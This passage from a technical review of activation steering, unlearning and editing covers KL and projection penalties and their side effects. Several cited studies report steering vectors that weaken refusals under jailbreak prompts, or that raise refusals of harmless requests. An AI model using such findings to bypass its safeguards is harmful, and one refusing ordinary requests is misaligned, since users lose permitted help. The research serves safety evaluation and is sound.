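The constant vector made the models refuse nearly everything or lose their ability to do mathematics. AlphaSteer kept almost all of their usefulness and most of the protection. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped 63% of harmful requests written in cipher. Projection can't steer the part of a harmful activation that lies in directions used by harmless prompts, which may be why the rest got through. *K* also holds only the activation at the last token of each harmless prompt, so it doesn't directly cover the words of an answer.

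Gradient projection is a looser version of the idea. It subtracts from each training gradient its component along the retain-loss gradient, which is the same subtraction GRACE uses to choose examples. If the task gradient is (2, 1) and the retain gradient is (1, 1), the update follows (0.5, −0.5). For a small step, the average retain loss stays the same. GRU controls the direction of unlearning updates for the same purpose.

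But an average can stay constant while individual examples get worse. If two retain examples have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is zero and the method protects neither. An exact null-space projection would protect both, and a KL penalty would increase as soon as either output changed. This may be one reason the KL penalty did better than gradient projection in the seven-method comparison. Neither AlphaSteer nor the null-space unlearning method has been compared with a KL penalty using the same target loss, so their good results don't show that projection is better.

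### Limiting where the intervention acts

A full-sequence steering vector is added at every token, including those the model generates. Bao and colleagues compared such vectors with prompt-only ones, which they added at just four prompt tokens. A prompt-only vector affects the model's output only through attention to the altered prompt.

They trained vectors to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers, and then gave the steered models a short version of the GSM8K mathematics test. The table shows accuracy, with steering success, scored from 0 to 2, in brackets.

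| Model | No steering | Instruction in the prompt | Full-sequence vector | Prompt-only vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 79.0% | 61.0% (1.03) | 10.7% (0.66) | 50.5% (0.36) |
| Gemma2-9B | 93.0% | 88.6% (1.33) | 8.6% (0.64) | 68.4% (0.49) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 93.4% (1.47) | 6.6% (0.75) | 78.2% (1.04) |

Full-sequence vectors destroyed most of the models' ability to solve the problems. On the Gemma models, prompt-only vectors preserved much more of it but also steered less, so part of the gain came from a weaker intervention. These prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, so altering four tokens may have little effect. On Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vector both steered better and preserved more of the model's problem-solving ability. Asking for the concept in the prompt did less damage than either vector and steered best on all three models.

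The advantage of steering only the prompt was less consistent on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Gemma2-2B scored 54.0% without steering, 41.5% with a full-sequence vector and 52.9% with a prompt-only one. Gemma2-9B fell from 74.0% to 54.2% with the full-sequence vector and to 55.4% with the prompt-only one, so restricting the vector to the prompt doesn't make it harmless. The restriction seems to help most when a model has to write out many steps, because a full-sequence vector disturbs every one of them.

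Bao and colleagues also reduced the full-sequence vectors to 80% and 50% of their strength, but this didn't remove the trade-off between general ability and resistance to prompts that told the model to avoid the concept. They didn't train any vector with a KL penalty. A developer could combine the two approaches by training a prompt-only vector with a KL penalty on ordinary mathematics problems.

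Another way to limit scope is to steer only when a prompt looks harmful, though the results depend on the detector. Sheng and colleagues tested a method that adds a refusal vector when an activation resembles those of harmful prompts, and all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests. The researchers think the method mistook the problems for harmful requests. Stickland and colleagues had much better results using Llama Guard 2 as the detector.

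The choice of layer matters even with a projection. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Phi-1.5's overlap with correct retain answers was 0.92 after changes to layers 10 to 15 but 0.67 after changes to layers 1 to 6. The projection is approximate, and the small errors it leaves in an early layer can grow in later layers. Changes to layers 18 to 23 did little damage but produced poor forgetting. Overlap on the forget set was 0.66, compared with 0.32 for the middle layers.

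Limiting which layers can train also made BLOCK-EM's feature penalty more effective. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained all layers on bad financial advice, they needed a penalty weight of 100,000 to reduce misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, and 12% of answers became incoherent. When they trained only the layers up to the blocked one, half that weight reduced misaligned answers from 38% to 3%, and about as many answers were incoherent as without the penalty.

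## Does a small divergence on the retain set mean little damage elsewhere?

A preservation penalty can bring the KL divergence on the retain set close to zero. It is tempting to conclude that the intervention has changed little besides its target, but that conclusion runs together three different claims:

1. The divergence is small on the retain prompts used in training.
2. It is small on new prompts of the same kind.
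3. The model's behaviour is intact on other kinds of prompts.

The penalty acts only on the training prompts. Each claim can be true while the next one is false.

### New prompts of the same kind

An optimiser can preserve a model's outputs on particular prompts while changing them on similar ones. Suppose a steering vector has 4,096 entries, and the next-token distributions on a small retain set depend on only 500 directions. The optimiser can then change the vector in the other 3,596 directions without affecting those distributions, but the outputs on a new prompt may depend on some of these directions.

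The editing method KLOD computes its penalty on the edit texts, and it protects paraphrases of them less well. After 3,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Jeong and colleagues found that the divergence among tokens other than the new answer was 0.55 nats on the edited prompts and 1.51 on paraphrases. With plain cross-entropy training, the divergence on the same paraphrases was 8.49 nats, so KLOD still prevented much of the divergence there.

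Testing on new prompts can also miss rare damage. If an intervention harmed 1% of such prompts, a random sample of 300 would contain no harmed prompts about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A developer who sees no damage in 300 prompts can therefore rule out a damage rate much above 1%, but not a rate of one in 1,000.

### What an average hides

A mean KL of 0.01 nats over 1,000 token positions can come from a KL of 0.01 nats at every position, or from 5 nats at each of two positions and zero at the other 998.

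If the divergence is spread evenly, at 0.01 nats per position, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2), or about 7 percentage points. A token might go from 50% to 57%. At a position with 5 nats, a token that the original model was certain of could fall to 0.7%. If that token is the "not" in a safety warning, losing it could reverse the warning's meaning.

The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the mean. Percentiles can distinguish the two cases, but only if they are taken over the right unit. Over single positions, the 99th percentile in the uneven case is zero, since only 0.2% of positions changed. If the positions come from 50 answers of 20 tokens each, and the two large changes fall in different answers, those two answers each average 0.25 nats. The 99th percentile over answers is then 0.25, compared with 0.01 in the even case.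 The percentiles that Jeong and colleagues report for KLOD also average within each prompt first, so a single large change in a long prompt would be diluted.

A small change can matter a lot if it comes early in an answer. Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time, and an intervention changes this to 88% and 12%. The KL at that position is 0.07 nats. If nothing else changes, the average over a 200-token answer is only 0.00035 nats. But six times as many answers now begin with "Sure", and the rest of an answer tends to follow from its opening.

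Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that the divergence caused by steering was largest in the first few tokens of an answer and then quickly levelled off. They computed their vectors, which encouraged compliance or a particular output format, from activation statistics, without a KL penalty.

Pinsker's inequality doesn't help much with whole answers, because per-token divergences add up along a text. A 200-token answer with a mean divergence of 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 2 nats, and at that total the inequality allows any event's probability to change by up to 100 percentage points.

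### Behaviour that the retain prompts don't cover

In the earlier two-parameter example, the penalty protected the retain prompts but increased the damage on other prompts. In real models, standard test questions can miss damage such as emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

KLOD provides evidence from a method that does use a KL penalty. The table gives its results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as CounterFact edits accumulate. General ability is the average score on five standard tests, which was 54.8 for the unedited model.

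| Edits | New answers on edited prompts | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.8% | 44.9% | 52.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 34.1% | 52.8 |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 29.5% | 50.5 |

At 500 edits, the model had kept most of its general ability, but the edits had changed more than half of its predictions on unrelated factual prompts. Between 500 and 1,000 edits, general ability held steady while locality fell by almost 11 points, a drop that a developer who checked only the five tests would have missed.

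### Eleven side effects at once

Researchers have measured side effects most broadly for steering, but mostly on interventions without a retain-set KL penalty. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation suite called SteerScope and applied it to 19 activation-steering methods, two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods on two Gemma-2 models. The training settings list no KL penalty on retain prompts, except possibly a "divergence weight" in one method, FLAS.

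The goal was to bring one of 500 concepts into the model's answers, and a judge model scored success from 0 to 2. The suite also scores eleven side effects: fluency, relevance to the instruction, four tests of ability, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues divided the change in each score by the range of its scale, then averaged the eleven results.

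No activation-steering method both expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompting method and did less damage. A-PSR, which learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token, raised the concept score by 1.30 on the 9-billion-parameter model, more than prompting did. But its side effects averaged 0.12, equivalent to losing 12 percentage points on every measure.

The result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both counts. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that does better than prompting.

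The average has the same weakness as a mean KL, because a gain on one measure can cancel a loss on another. Weak steering sometimes improved scores, including MMLU accuracy. The ranking of methods also differed between measures, and the rate of refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most other measures. Good scores on ability tests are therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't started refusing too much.

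Yang and colleagues also tested the interventions on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the smaller model, each compared with the unsteered model in the same language. DiffMean computes the steering vector by averaging activation differences, and HyperSteer generates it with a trained network.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
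|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The target effect was almost the same in the other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance roughly doubled for HyperSteer and DiffMean. On the larger model, the loss grew for 14 of the 15 methods that worked well enough in English to compare. Testing only in English would have shown that these interventions worked but underestimated the loss of relevance.

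GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge model, scores concept, relevance and fluency. In an earlier test of the same scoring method, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as strongly as different people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

### Which behaviours change together?

A suite can't reveal damage to anything outside its fixed list of measures. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used a much longer list of 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, and asked whether a developer could predict the damage before steering. They studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built vectors by averaging activations, with no KL penalty, and kept the roughly 50 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted.

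For each vector, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five steering strengths. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. The slopes of these scores against steering strength form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

Between 33% and 50% of the off-target entries were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Many of the side effects were versions of the same change, since a single pattern, mostly a contrast between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix.

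The effects were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects in such a pair.

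To forecast an effect, Ong and colleagues learned two things from ordinary text without steering. One is a matrix *W* that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. The other is a probe *r*ⱼ that estimates behaviour *j* from the later activations. The forecast for steering along **v**ᵢ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

For example, the vector (1, 0) and the refusal probe (0, 1) have a dot product of 0. But if *W* maps the vector to (0.6, −0.8), the dot product becomes −0.8, so the forecast is fewer refusals.

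The next table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects. It gives the range of average rank correlations across the three models. The researchers ran two tests, withholding all measurements for a steering vector in one and all measurements of an affected behaviour in the other.

| Method | New steering vector | New affected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of vectors | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
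| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copying effects from the most similar vector or behaviour | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement on other prompts | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

The forecast is more accurate than cosine similarity but far less accurate than measuring the effects. It is better at predicting direction. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

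Knowing how strongly a behaviour usually responds to steering was more useful for predicting the size of an effect. This suggests testing the most sensitive behaviours first, whatever the vector's target, and using the forecast to decide which other behaviours to test.

These results depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings matched its ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. The forecasts also covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably.

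### Steering and refusals

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked in more depth at one behaviour, how often models give unsafe answers to harmful requests. They steered six models with vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. These vectors also came from averaged activations, without a KL penalty.

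On plain requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points, although a self-awareness vector raised it from 4% to 42% in Qwen2.5-14B. When the prompts also tried to get around the model's refusals, the changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. A vector that made the Qwen models less likely to answer harmful requests also made them refuse many more harmless ones.

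Li and colleagues trace the effect to overlap with a refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. In the five models with about 7 billion parameters or more, steering vectors weakened refusals when they pointed against this direction and strengthened them when they pointed along it. The correlation between overlap and the change in unsafe answers was between −0.92 and −0.95. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no clear relationship.

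The correlations are strong, but the p-value for the smallest model implies that each correlation uses only about nine vectors. Removing the overlapping component from the vectors reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If that component were the whole cause, removing it should have eliminated nearly all of the change. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the component.

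Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. The two studies share only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the correlations above come from jailbreak prompts, which Ong and colleagues didn't use. The disagreement is still a good reason not to treat low overlap as proof that a vector is safe.

CAST repaired such vectors, which is encouraging for constrained training. The broader studies can't show how much a retain-set penalty would reduce the side effects they found. They are more useful for helping developers decide which behaviours to test.

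### What to check after training

The most basic check is to compute the KL on prompts kept out of training, including some closely related to the target. The developer should report the divergence at answer positions separately, and give high percentiles over answers as well as the mean. The largest divergence at any single position in each answer is also worth recording, because averaging within an answer can hide it.

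The model should then write its own answers, because a KL on fixed text doesn't measure what happens after an opening that the text never contains. Several samples per prompt are needed to notice that an opening's probability has risen from 2% to 12%, and the samples should include any stronger settings users can choose. Looking at individual prompts also helps, since a vector's effect can vary widely between them. Braun (2025) also stresses this variation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

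Capability tests cover damage that neighbouring prompts may miss, but each score should be reported separately. When Jeong and colleagues applied an ordinary fine-tuning editor to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average over their five tests rose from 15.3 after 1,000 edits to 32.4 after 3,000, while the share of edits that worked fell from almost 100% to 0.7%. The higher average was not evidence that the model had recovered. Evaluations should also test refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and include prompts in other languages if people will use them.

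Researchers should compare the damage from two methods only when both have the same effect on the target. *The Halt Vector* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a penalty on movement away from an intended direction rather than a KL penalty. At a penalty weight of 16, the KL was indistinguishable from that of an unedited model. But movement along the intended direction had also fallen to 0.5% of its unpenalised size, so the paper treats the result as uninformative.

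Less extreme cases are easier to misread. Suppose method A achieves a target gain of 2 with a retain KL of 0.04 nats, and method B achieves a gain of 1 with a KL of 0.015 nats. Method A has the lower KL when the two are compared at the same gain. For small changes, halving A's strength halves its gain and divides its KL by four, so at a gain of 1 its KL is 0.01 nats.
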